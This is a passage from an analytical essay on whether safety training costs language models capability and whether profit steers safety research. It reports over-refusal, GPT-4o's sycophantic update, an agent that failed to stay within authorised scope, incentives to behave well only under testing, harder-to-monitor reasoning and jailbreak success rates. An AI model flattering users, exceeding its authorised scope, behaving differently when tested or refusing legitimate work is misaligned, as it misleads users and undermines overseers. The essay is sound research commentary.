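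Advocates can fairly claim that safety researchers turned human feedback into a practical method, and that it made language models much easier to use and ChatGPT better than imitation alone would have. But they can't claim that human feedback alone made a useless model valuable, or that the industry would otherwise have gone long without a useful chatbot. The training that most pleased OpenAI's customers put helpfulness first, so its success supports collecting human feedback more than it supports paying researchers to make models safe.

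## Does alignment training raise or lower measured capability?

InstructGPT pleased OpenAI's customers while losing points on several academic tests, so whether alignment training costs capability depends partly on the test. It depends at least as much on the baseline. Suppose a developer tests three versions of the same model and gets these invented scores:

| Version | Score on a capability test |
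| --- | --- |
| Base model | 60 |
| Helpful-only model | 72 |
| Released model, trained to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests | 70 |

The performance tax is the baseline's score minus the released model's score. With the base model as the baseline, the tax is 60 − 70 = −10, a gain. With the helpful-only model, it is 72 − 70 = +2, a loss. The −10 covers everything the developer did after pretraining, combining a gain of 12 from making the model helpful with a loss of 2 from making it safe. A company that wants a useful product will build something like the helpful-only model anyway, so people deciding whether to fund safety research should care mainly about the +2, which isolates the effect of safety training.

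### GPT-4 and its base model

AE Studio's comparison of GPT-4 with its base model mixes two changes in the same way, as a commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* pointed out. Teaching a model to answer requests makes it more useful and arguably more dangerous, while teaching it to withhold dangerous answers makes it safer and perhaps slightly less useful. Together, the two changes can produce a large gain even if the safety training alone lowers capability.

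RLHF barely changed GPT-4's capability in the narrow sense of exam performance. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the base model with the RLHF version on multiple-choice questions from professional and academic exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF version 74.0%, with gains on some exams and losses on others. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's ability at exams came mainly from pretraining, but found that the later training improved factual accuracy and made the model behave more as OpenAI wanted. Multiple-choice questions suit a base model because it only has to continue the text with the right letter. The RLHF version would probably have done much better than the base model at a task like writing a polite letter to a landlord.

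Another commenter said that if there were a real alignment tax, the base model would be hard to get good work from but would show great competence with the right prompt and some luck, while the aligned model would work reliably at a lower level. The exam results are evidence against such a hidden loss in GPT-4, at least for the knowledge and reasoning that exams test.

### The cost of creating a technique and the cost of running it

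A company pays what Leike called a development tax once, but the drawbacks of a slower or less obliging model recur every time somebody uses it. Suppose safety data cost a company $1 million, and the finished model wrongly refuses one legitimate request in 1,000. At a billion requests a month, users would run into a million wrongful refusals monthly, and that number would grow with usage while the $1 million stayed fixed.

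One of AE Studio's critics used this distinction to argue that RLHF might make an aligned model easier to create but less useful to run. People who compare answers without detailed instructions will probably consider both ethics and usefulness, so a developer would have to do extra work to separate them. But the finished model refuses some requests, and users often complain about this. AE Studio replied in *The case for a negative alignment tax* that treating refusals as a lack of capability "might be a stretch", because RLHF accounts for much bigger differences between GPT-4 and its base model. This reply again uses the base model as the baseline, but a helpful-only GPT-4 would have most of those differences too, without the refusals.

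The claim about creation cost is also doubtful. Anthropic collected its helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons separately in 2022, so this was affordable even then.

### Anthropic's results in 2022

AE Studio took its best-known evidence from the same Anthropic project. Bai and colleagues used RLHF to train models of several sizes, up to 52 billion parameters, and compared each with its base model on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and text completion. RLHF lowered the small models' scores but raised those of the 13-billion- and 52-billion-parameter models.

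The large models gained from RLHF only when the prompt contained no worked examples. When it included a few, they scored about the same with RLHF as without it. This suggests that RLHF mainly taught them to recognise what a question was asking for, which a large base model can also learn from examples in the prompt.

The results for programming were similar. Bai and colleagues applied RLHF to models that had received extra training on Python code, although the human feedback contained hardly any code. The largest model got better at programming, but they called the improvements modest and found that a base code model with a couple of examples in its prompt did slightly better than the RLHF version. When they put buggy code in the prompt, the RLHF version had no advantage.

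They also warned that all the human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models. The small models therefore learned from judgments about answers unlike their own, which might explain some of their losses.

One of their experiments comes closer to isolating the effect of safety training on capability. They trained reward models on comparisons of both helpfulness and harmlessness, then increased the weight on harmlessness tenfold. Accuracy at judging helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in the largest. Reward models judge answers rather than write them, so this is indirect evidence that a large assistant can learn to refuse without losing much helpfulness. The result fits the optimism of the time. Askell and colleagues had reported in 2021 that modest interventions did not harm large models, and Ouyang and colleagues called RLHF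 a "low-tax alignment technique" despite InstructGPT's losses in capability.

### Calibration and variety

Accuracy scores don't measure some of the changes that RLHF makes, such as changes in calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A model that gives 100 answers with 80% confidence is well calibrated if 80 of them are correct and overconfident if only 60 are. A company needs good calibration if it wants to pass uncertain answers to a human expert.

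*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the method, notes that base models often have well-calibrated probabilities and that RLHF can make them less so by shifting probability towards the likeliest answers. But in *SuperHF* (2023), RLHF slightly improved the calibration of a LLaMA base model, reducing the error from 0.0212 to 0.0162, though it worsened calibration in a model already trained to follow instructions. Users can get around some of the damage by asking a model how confident it is. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that the confidence GPT-4 states in words or numbers is much better calibrated than the model's internal probabilities.

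The loss of variety seems more consistent. Bai and colleagues wrote that models typically have a much narrower range of outputs after reinforcement learning. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites a study by Kirk and colleagues in which models trained with RLHF gave less diverse answers than models trained only with supervised fine-tuning.

The training objective explains why. The best possible balance between the reward and the β-weighted penalty for drifting from the starting model gives each answer a probability proportional to

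starting probability × e^(reward / β)

Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two answers before training, and one has a reward 1 point higher, which corresponds to people preferring it about 73% of the time. If β is 1, the trained model will also give that answer about 73% of the time. If β is 0.1, it will give that answer more than 99.99% of the time, even though people prefer the other one about 27% of the time.

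This calculation uses no safety data, so a helpful-only model would lose variety in the same way. The loss comes from the training method, and how much it matters depends on the task. It makes no difference when adding up a column of figures, but someone who wants 20 different slogans may get 20 versions of the same one. Researchers have tried to restore variety, sometimes making alignment worse. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) examines a related loss, in how far a prompt can steer a model towards different perspectives.

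### The "safety tax" on reasoning models

More direct measurements of the capability lost to safety training come from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, tested three such models with 32 billion parameters each. Other researchers had made all three from one ordinary model, Qwen-32B-instruct, using different reasoning data.

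Huang and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 1,000 harmful requests with suitable replies. They used two sets of examples:

- **DirectRefusal**, in which the whole chain of thought is a single fixed sentence saying that the model should not answer, followed by a refusal
- **SafeChain**, built by another group, in which the model reasons about the request at length before it declines

They then measured accuracy on two sets of math problems, AIME24 and MATH500, and on GPQA, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice questions. To measure harm, they gave the models 1,000 new prompts and had another model judge the answers. The table shows the results for s1.1-32B, the model they studied most closely.

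| Version | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary model, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Reasoning model after DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Reasoning model after SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training made the model much more accurate but more than tripled its harmful answers. Safety training with DirectRefusal then nearly eliminated the harmful answers, but left the model worse at reasoning than before reasoning training. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by about 7 points. Measured against the model before reasoning training, however, the SafeChain version is more than 15 points better at reasoning, so its developer could advertise a negative tax by choosing that baseline.

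DirectRefusal lowered the three models' accuracy on GPQA by about 15 to 23 points. SafeChain lowered it by 7 points for s1.1-32B and 8 points for LIMO, but only 1 point for a DeepSeek model. A larger DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, and Huang and colleagues suspected that they did less damage to the smaller one because they resembled its own reasoning. The examples also improved safety less. The DeepSeek model's harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%, and LIMO's rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

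SafeChain reported that its data made models safer and also improved reasoning on some tests. When Huang and colleagues trained s1.1-32B on that data, its accuracy fell on all three tests. The fall on AIME24, from 40% to 30%, is weak evidence because it amounts to only three of the test's 30 questions. But accuracy on MATH500 also fell, from 91.6% to 87.4%, or 21 questions out of 500.

An example shows what may have gone wrong. When Huang and colleagues asked for a Spanish swear word beginning with "f", the reasoning model worked out a correct answer. After SafeChain training, the model still tried to help, but it listed several other swear words and wrongly concluded that Spanish had no direct equivalent beginning with that letter. The training seems to have made it worse at the task without teaching it to refuse.

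The study is good evidence that crude safety training can greatly reduce a model's capability. DirectRefusal took only ten minutes on eight graphics processors, but it removed about half of the model's accuracy. This is not very surprising, since 1,000 examples had taught a reasoning model to stop after one sentence. A careful developer would probably mix in ordinary problems so that the model kept practising its reasoning. Huang and colleagues also used only supervised fine-tuning, and said their findings might not hold for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning for the corresponding stage of R1, and said it aimed to make the model more helpful and harmless while also refining its reasoning.

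### Attempts to remove the loss

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss of general performance that safety fine-tuning will "inevitably" cause. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it better, as an actual fall in the reasoning score after safety training, which leaves open whether the score falls at all. This comparison starts from a model that can already reason, so it doesn't credit safety training with the gains from reasoning training.

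Much of the newer work tries to explain the loss and reduce it. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes the loss to a mismatch between the safety examples and the text the model would naturally produce, which fits what Huang and colleagues suspected about DeepSeek. It reports that refining the examples to be closer to the model's own output gave reasoning accuracy 30.2% higher than ordinary safety fine-tuning did.

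But ordinary safety fine-tuning is an easy baseline to beat. DirectRefusal reduced s1.1-32B's average accuracy from about 63% to 32%. A method that left it at 60% would be 28 points better than DirectRefusal but still about 3 points worse than no safety training.

Researchers have tried other remedies, such as filtering the safety examples for quality or freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. The same 2026 paper cites a finding that shorter reasoning in the safety examples gives a better balance of safety and reasoning. But DirectRefusal's examples contained almost no reasoning and still did damage, so length is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The 2025 survey notes that earlier remedies still left a slight loss.

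*SAVeR²* uses reinforcement learning, the case that Huang and colleagues left open. It first fine-tunes the model to consider safety while reasoning, then selects training prompts of moderate difficulty, and finally trains the model with several automatically checkable rewards. The method draws on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each answer against the model's other answers to the same prompt. If a prompt is so easy that every answer succeeds, or so hard that every answer fails, all the scores equal the average and the model learns nothing from them. The method's stated aim is to improve safety without compromising general capability.

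A method that made models safer without reducing their capability would remove one reason for developers to avoid safety training, but AE Studio's claim requires a gain. For reasoning models, the evidence that safety training produces a gain is limited. It is mainly the SafeChain results that Huang and colleagues contradicted and DeepSeek's account of a training stage that had other aims besides safety.

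### The ten papers

In February 2025, Rosenblatt of AE Studio offered more evidence, listing ten papers as examples of how techniques "often framed as 'safety measures'" also improve performance. The table sorts the papers by the results he attributes to them in his summaries.

| Method | Reported benefit | Kind of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aligner | A small added model corrects another model's answers, making them more helpful, harmless and honest | Safety method with a gain |
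| RAG-Reward | Fewer invented facts when a model answers from retrieved documents | Safety method with a gain, if honesty counts as safety |
| Shepherd | A small model criticises answers better than much larger ones | General performance |
| Zero-shot verification | A model checks its own steps and gets more problems right | General performance |
| Critique fine-tuning | A model learns mathematics better by criticising wrong solutions | General performance |
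| Step-KTO | Feedback on each step improves mathematics | General performance |
| Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking | A model plans better by combining and refining its own answers | General performance |
| Feature Guided Activation Additions | Developers can steer a model's output more precisely | General performance |
| Multi-objective RLHF | Developers get models with different balances of helpfulness, harmlessness and humour | Trade-off between aims |
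| Averaging a model's parameters from before and after RLHF | The model keeps more of its original ability | Documents a tax |

Six of the ten are general methods for getting better answers or better control, which a developer with no interest in safety would have good reason to use. Rosenblatt counts the planning method because it "aligns" the process a model uses to produce its answer, but by that standard most capability research would count as alignment research.

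Aligner is the best example, since it improves both harmlessness and helpfulness. But it adds computation to every answer, because a second model has to process it. The most important missing comparison is with a correcting model trained only for helpfulness, which might improve the answers just as much. Multi-objective RLHF produces "Pareto-optimal" models, which cannot do better on one aim without doing worse on another. This contradicts Rosenblatt, who takes the result as evidence that developers need not sacrifice one aim for another.

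The last paper in the table is an odd choice for the list because it reports a "pronounced" alignment tax. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) took a 3-billion-parameter model that could already follow instructions and trained it further on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They used the starting model as their baseline, so the large benefit of turning a base model into an assistant did not hide the cost of the later training. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension scores kept falling. Common sense scores rose at first and then fell, so a developer who stopped early could have reported a gain on those tests.

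Lin and colleagues then reduced the loss by averaging the model's parameters from before and after RLHF. In an equal mixture, a parameter that was 0.2 before RLHF and 0.6 after it would become 0.4. For a given level of reward, this preserved more of the original abilities than nearly every other method they tried. Using different proportions in different layers worked even better. On Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, this improved version raised the win rate against GPT-4's answers from 8.1% to 9.3% and the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9.

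Those figures show that averaging reduces the tax, not that the tax is negative, because Zephyr, the model used for comparison, had already had preference training. Lin and colleagues acknowledged that they had not fully eliminated the tax, and even Rosenblatt, summarizing their work, claims only a "minimal loss" of the model's earlier knowledge.

### Rewarding each step of reasoning

Step-KTO, which gives a model feedback on each step as well as on the final answer, belongs to a more promising group of methods. AE Studio's main example was o1, although OpenAI's documentation did not confirm that o1 used the method.

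Even confirmation would not settle the question, because o1 differed from earlier models in other ways. A proper test would train two copies of a model on the same problems, rewarding one for each step and the other only for final answers, and then measure both accuracy and safety. OpenAI's earlier work on process supervision measured only accuracy.

DeepSeek's R1 shows that a model can reason as well as o1 without being rewarded for each step. According to Huang and colleagues, R1 matched o1 on benchmarks after reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, which they distinguish from models that reward the reasoning process. Researchers at Cisco also reported that automatically generated jailbreak attacks on R1 had a 100% success rate.

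The contrast with o1 does not establish that rewarding correct steps makes a model safer, because the two models came from different companies, whose safety training could also explain the difference. All three of Huang and colleagues' models gave more harmful answers after reasoning training, which suggests that learning to reason does not by itself teach a model to resist misuse. o1's resistance to jailbreaks therefore more likely comes from OpenAI's safety training than from its reasoning training. Step rewards probably improve mathematical performance, but how much safety they add is still unknown.

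### Where the gains and losses appear

The results are easier to reconcile once each has its baseline beside it.

| Kind of training | Baseline | Effect on capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RLHF on a large base model | The base model | Much more useful, with little or no gain on knowledge tests when the base model gets examples |
| RLHF on a small model that already follows instructions | The same model before RLHF | Losses in translation and reading |
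| Fine-tuning a reasoning model to refuse | The same model before safety training | Losses of 1 to 43 points, depending on the model, examples and test |
| Feedback on each step in mathematics | Feedback on final answers only | Higher accuracy |

Teaching a model to follow instructions or reason correctly produces the clearest capability gains, but a company would want to do that even if it had no interest in safety. The clearest losses come from teaching a model to refuse, although these seem smaller in larger models and with better-matched examples. These results lend some support to AE Studio's hope that developers can make models safe with little loss of capability, but not to its claim that safety itself makes models more capable.

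A large developer could provide much better evidence by training a helpful-only model and a safe model from the same base, with the same computation, and publishing both sets of scores. The comparison would need to include long tasks and legitimate requests that sound dangerous, because a model can score as well as before on a mathematics test and still refuse a chemist's legitimate request.

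## Which safety work earns money, and where companies put their effort

If critics are right that profit redirects safety research, companies will do plenty of work on making models follow instructions and neglect problems that customers don't notice. Researchers have tested parts of this prediction by checking which safety scores rise as models become more capable and counting what companies publish.

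### Safety tests that follow capability

To find out how far safety tests overlap with capability, Ren and colleagues first needed a single number for how capable a model is. They took 26 openly available chat models, with between half a billion and 180 billion parameters, and collected their scores on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each test so that the average model scored 0 and every test had the same spread. Then they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most:

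capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is a model's rescaled score on one test, and each w is that test's weight. The capability score ranged from −7.56 for the smallest model to 4.85 for the strongest. It accounted for about 71% of the variation across the 12 tests, so a model that did well on one usually did well on the others.

Next they compared the models' order on capability with their order on each safety test, using Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties, the formula is

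ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Take five models that rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four of them are one place out, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%. Identical orders give 100%, unrelated orders give about zero and opposite orders give −100%.

For comparison, Ren and colleagues noted that math scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at 81.5%. Their own capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and they treated correlations below 40% as low. In the table, a higher test score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means more capable models did worse.

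| What the test measures | Test | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether people like the answers | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Whether people like the answers | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Hard questions used in research on supervising superhuman systems | GPQA and QuALITY | 77.7% and 88.8% |
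| Calibration on general knowledge | Root mean square calibration error | 20.1% |
| Bias | Three tests | −37.3% to 33.2% |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Three kinds of attack | −42.8% to −28.4% |
| Behaviour in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy test | −66.8% |
| Lack of knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | WMDP | −87.5% to −81.1% |

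MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena matter most here because they are common measures of how well a model matches human preferences. In MT-Bench, a language model grades answers to 80 multi-part questions, and in Chatbot Arena, people vote between answers from two anonymous models. Both rank models much as an ordinary capability test would. The amount of computation used to train a model predicted its rank about as well as capability tests did, with correlations of 79.8% for MT-Bench and 61.5% for Chatbot Arena. A company could therefore improve its score by training a larger model and then announce progress on alignment.

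The results for ethics depend on whether a test measures knowledge or behaviour. More capable models were better at recognising what people consider wrong, but they behaved somewhat worse in games that gave them chances to harm others or seek power, and they more often told users what they wanted to hear. More capable models also had more dangerous knowledge, which is almost inevitable because a model that knows more biology will usually know more about pathogens.

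Ren and colleagues also give an example of a company using the wrong kind of test. BBQ, a bias test, has some ambiguous questions, where the right answer is that nobody can tell, and others where the passage supplies the answer. The second set mostly measures reading comprehension, and scores on it have a 76.8% correlation with capability. BBQ's creators included that set only for comparison, but Google DeepMind reported results on it as evidence of safety.

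These correlations only partly show which safety work earns money. They identify the improvements that a company will probably get anyway as its models become more capable, but a bank may also pay for resistance to jailbreaks, which does not rise with capability.

### What a high correlation proves

If a safety test correlates strongly with capability, researchers can't use it to tell safety progress from general progress when they compare different models. The correlation does not mean that alignment research makes models more capable, because larger models will do better on both MT-Bench and a mathematics exam even if nobody improves the alignment training. Even among base models, MT-Bench correlated with capability at 64.2%, and some of the best base models beat many chat models. To test AE Studio's claim, researchers have to compare the same model with and without a technique, which Ren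 and colleagues did not try to do.

The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also rewards accuracy, and across chat models its correlation with accuracy was 95.5%. This makes it misleading for comparing the calibration of different models, but researchers can still use it to compare two calibration methods on a single model, where accuracy may hardly change. Ren and colleagues accept this but doubt that researchers will keep to such limits once a test becomes popular. In image recognition, researchers had proposed safety measures that controlled for capability, but later researchers gradually moved away from them.

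A rank correlation also doesn't show how often models fail. If three models, from least to most capable, invent facts in 20%, 15% and 10% of their answers, the correlation is 100%, but the most capable model still invents facts in one answer out of ten. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to leave problems that scale will solve and work on those that will remain or get worse. This is good advice if scale solves a problem before the problem does serious harm, but the correlation doesn't show when scale will solve it.

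A low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good either, as they point out. A test with random scores would have a correlation near zero.

Ren and colleagues' harshest conclusion, that alignment theory is a "counterproductive paradigm" for choosing safety research, goes further than their evidence. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure whether people, or a model standing in for them, like an answer, but Wentworth was worried about answers that people like and shouldn't. Ren and colleagues concede that if dangerous exceptions persist in more capable models, current alignment tests fail to capture them. Their results are a good reason to distrust the tests, and companies that advertise with them, but a much weaker reason to give up the underlying research questions.

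### Newer studies

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026) is the closest thing to a replication. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests, then dropped eight tests that barely separated the models or gave unreliable rankings. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour had stronger links with capability tests than with other tests of the same subject. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the link was negative, so more capable models did worse. The main findings held for models from before and after October 2024, which suggests that the pattern Ren and colleagues found was not limited to older models.

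Refusal was an exception. Some tests measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and others measure over-refusal, the tendency to refuse harmless ones. Models that did better on one did worse on the other, and neither result simply followed capability. Training models to refuse is therefore a good candidate for safety work that doesn't come automatically with greater capability, and it visibly annoys users.

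Desai and colleagues also found that a test's scoring method was a better predictor than its subject of which tests gave similar rankings. Some of the low correlations in the earlier study may therefore be partly due to format, because its capability tests have fixed correct answers while its jailbreak tests score free text. This objection doesn't apply to the MT-Bench result, since that test also scores free text and still correlates with capability.

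Tests of AI agents, which take actions as well as answering questions, have similar problems. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four of these tests on up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to read records of what an agent did and decide whether it was unsafe. Under the official scoring rule, the results correlated at 0.76 with a standard test of general knowledge. When Wang and colleagues rescored the same answers, counting only how often a model correctly judged a harmless record safe, the correlation was 0.16. The official rule also has a serious flaw, because a program that answers "unsafe" every time would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models.

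Another test, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. It does not score refusals separately, so an agent that tries and fails gets the same score as one that refuses. The safest model by this measure was Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smallest tested.

Wang and colleagues then looked at behaviour outside the four tests. Models with more knowledge did better at retail customer service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). This fits the redirection worry, since customers pay for good service and rarely see the other behaviour. But the study is a small preprint, and each model ran only once per test. Its own results show how small samples can mislead. With seven models, two of the safety tests appeared to trade off against each other (−0.64), but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. Ren and colleagues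 used 26 models, but half of them came from two families, Qwen and Llama.

### What companies publish

Safety scores are weak evidence of where researchers spend their time. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They put each paper in one category and considered how much reputation, regulation and usefulness would motivate a company to do such work. The last column summarises their judgments about usefulness.

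| Area | Papers | Would it make products more useful? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | Yes, greatly |
| Mechanistic interpretability (explaining a model's inner workings) | 19 | Indirectly, by helping engineers understand models |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Yes, by allowing use where errors are costly |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Somewhat, through lessons about improving models |
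| Reducing power-seeking | 3 | It could make them less useful |
| Honest AI | 3 | Yes, significantly |
| Safety by design (alternatives to today's methods) | 2 | Unlikely in the near term |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Only by allowing wider use |
| Model organisms (small models built to misbehave) | 1 | Hardly |
| Safety of many interacting systems | 0 | Yes, as AI agents spread |
| Control of models that may be misaligned | 0 | Only by allowing wider use |

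The distribution of papers mostly fits the redirection worry. The area with the largest commercial benefit has the most papers. Five areas with little direct benefit to products (power-seeking, safety by design, unlearning, model organisms and control) have eight papers between them, or 10% of the total.

Two areas don't fit this pattern. Interpretability has 19 papers even though it benefits customers only indirectly, and Delaney and colleagues suspected that Anthropic's history and values explained this better than ordinary business motives. Honest AI would be worth a lot to companies but has only three papers. Companies may be keeping valuable results to themselves, or the problem may be hard.

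The feedback category also mixes product work with research far from any product, such as debate, one of the more complex methods that interested Christiano. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on the parts that were ready to use, because the returns come sooner and are more certain. A count of papers by category can't show whether they were right.

Counting papers has other weaknesses. A paper may represent the work of two people or thirty. Companies have good reason to keep some robustness research secret, because attackers could learn from it. The search also missed relevant work at DeepMind on interacting systems, partly because the titles lacked the right keywords. Research on control had barely begun, and Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper that explicitly used the idea.

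They predicted that companies would still have little reason to study model organisms, interacting systems and safety by design. They wisely allowed that Anthropic, which had pioneered work on model organisms, might be an exception in that area. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes model organisms as a testing ground for alignment methods and quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment stress-testing team at Anthropic, on their value.

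### Later and wider counts

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) gives a larger count, covering generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Of the 9,439 papers, 1,178 were on safety and reliability. By raw totals, safety made up about 15% of the companies' papers and about 12% of the universities'. Judging by what they published, the companies were not neglecting safety research as a whole.

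The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing models before release, while their attention to bias declined. Only 4% of their papers dealt with high-stakes problems in products already in use, such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial advice, invented facts and copyright. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have little reason to publicise harm caused by their own products.

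Nielsen fears a different kind of neglect, that of distant dangers no customer notices, whereas people have already sued companies over some of the harms on this list. A company may avoid publishing on a problem because it is too remote to affect sales, or because publishing could embarrass the company in court.

Commercial motives are unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because the universities, which don't sell chatbots, did only slightly better, at 6%. They lack data, since only the companies can see how millions of people use their products. Companies also have strong reasons to reduce invented facts, so they may be doing some of the missing research internally.

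Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten major conferences and found that safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The conferences also grew, so the number of safety papers rose from roughly 35 a year to about 1,300. Work on unprofitable problems could therefore have grown even if its share of safety research has fallen.

Silva complains of a different imbalance. Only 11% of the safety papers mention harm that affects society directly, compared with 78% of AI ethics papers, and 94% of the safety papers rely on automated measurements. The gap between 11% and 78% comes partly from the method. Each paper could belong to only one class, and ethics was defined to include discrimination and loss of privacy, so papers about those harms would mostly count as ethics. The reliance on automated measurements is more worrying given the problems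 with safety tests, because researchers can improve a score without improving what it is supposed to measure.

Researchers also leave speculative work for reasons other than money. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, long promoted agent foundations, the attempt to define ideas such as agency and optimisation rigorously. According to Delaney and colleagues, it moved away from this work because it had become "increasingly pessimistic" about getting significant results in time. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, by contrast, told Transformer that he quit his AI safety job because he thinks current methods will be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, however, said that people had put less effort than he had hoped into developing methods for overseeing stronger AI, although the methods had worked better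 than he expected.

The evidence supports a moderate version of the redirection worry. Companies publish most where safety and product quality overlap, but they also do some work with no obvious market. Nobody has shown that the profitable work takes people away from the rest. Showing this would require data on how many researchers and how much computing power each company gave to each problem over several years, which companies rarely publish.

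### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to align systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured up to that date. The promise did not cover later purchases, so if OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold over the four years, the promised amount would end up as only 2% of the total.

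Even so, the team apparently did not receive it. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that its allocation never came close to 20%. Sutskever and Leike left that month, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote when he resigned that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and he went on to do similar research at Anthropic.

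The episode is good evidence about OpenAI's priorities in 2023 and 2024. The team studied how to supervise systems far beyond human ability, work that had little to offer customers at the time, and it lost when it competed with products for scarce computing power. The episode doesn't show how OpenAI divides its computing power now or what other companies do, but it is a reason to judge a company by the resources its safety researchers receive rather than those it promises them, because a promise can improve the company's reputation as soon as the company makes it.

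### When users liked the wrong thing

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, days after releasing it. The update had made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, endorsed bad ideas and encouraged people's doubts and anger. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

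A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs give the frank answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. The model learns from

total reward = main reward + w × thumbs reward

where w is the weight on users' reactions. With w at 0.2, the frank answer wins by 0.90 to 0.78. With w at 1, the flattering answer wins by 1.5 to 1.3. The change comes at w = 0.5, and nobody has to want a flatterer for the model to become one.

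OpenAI's checks before the release mostly looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific release test for sycophancy, and it went ahead. The updated model was worse than the previous one, but it did better on the measures closest to what customers wanted.

OpenAI optimised for what users approved of, and the model's behaviour got worse, which is a serious problem for anyone who treats commercial success as a sign of alignment. This fits Ren and colleagues' finding that more capable chat models did better with voters and worse on sycophancy. Advocates can fairly reply that the public noticed and OpenAI reversed the change within days, so the flattery was bad for business. But this flattery was unusually obvious, and a model that agreed with its users only slightly too often might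 please them for years.

### When misalignment cost a release

GPT-6.1 Astra is a much better example for the advocates. OpenAI had planned to release the model publicly in October 2026. Reuters, following a Wall Street Journal report, said OpenAI shelved the release in September because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Customers give agents access to their files, accounts and computers, so they have a strong interest in agents doing only what they authorised. If alignment research could have fixed the fault in time, it would have been worth as much to OpenAI as the delayed release. This kind of demand will probably grow as companies sell systems that act with less supervision. It can exist even if alignment doesn't make models more capable, as long as companies can't sell a capable model without it.

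However, the value of the research depends on the company's willingness to hold a model back. A less careful developer might have released the model, and the research would have been worth much less to it until something went wrong. A release test also gives the company an incentive to train the model to behave during tests, which is probably quicker than removing the fault. The case is also evidence against the idea that ordinary commercial development will deliver alignment by itself, since OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to build an agent that stayed within its limits and had not yet managed to.

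### When safety may cost performance

Developers seem to face a less welcome choice with monitoring. A person or another model can read a reasoning model's chain of thought and catch a plan to cheat or deceive. Reports about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, indicated that its reasoning had become harder to monitor.

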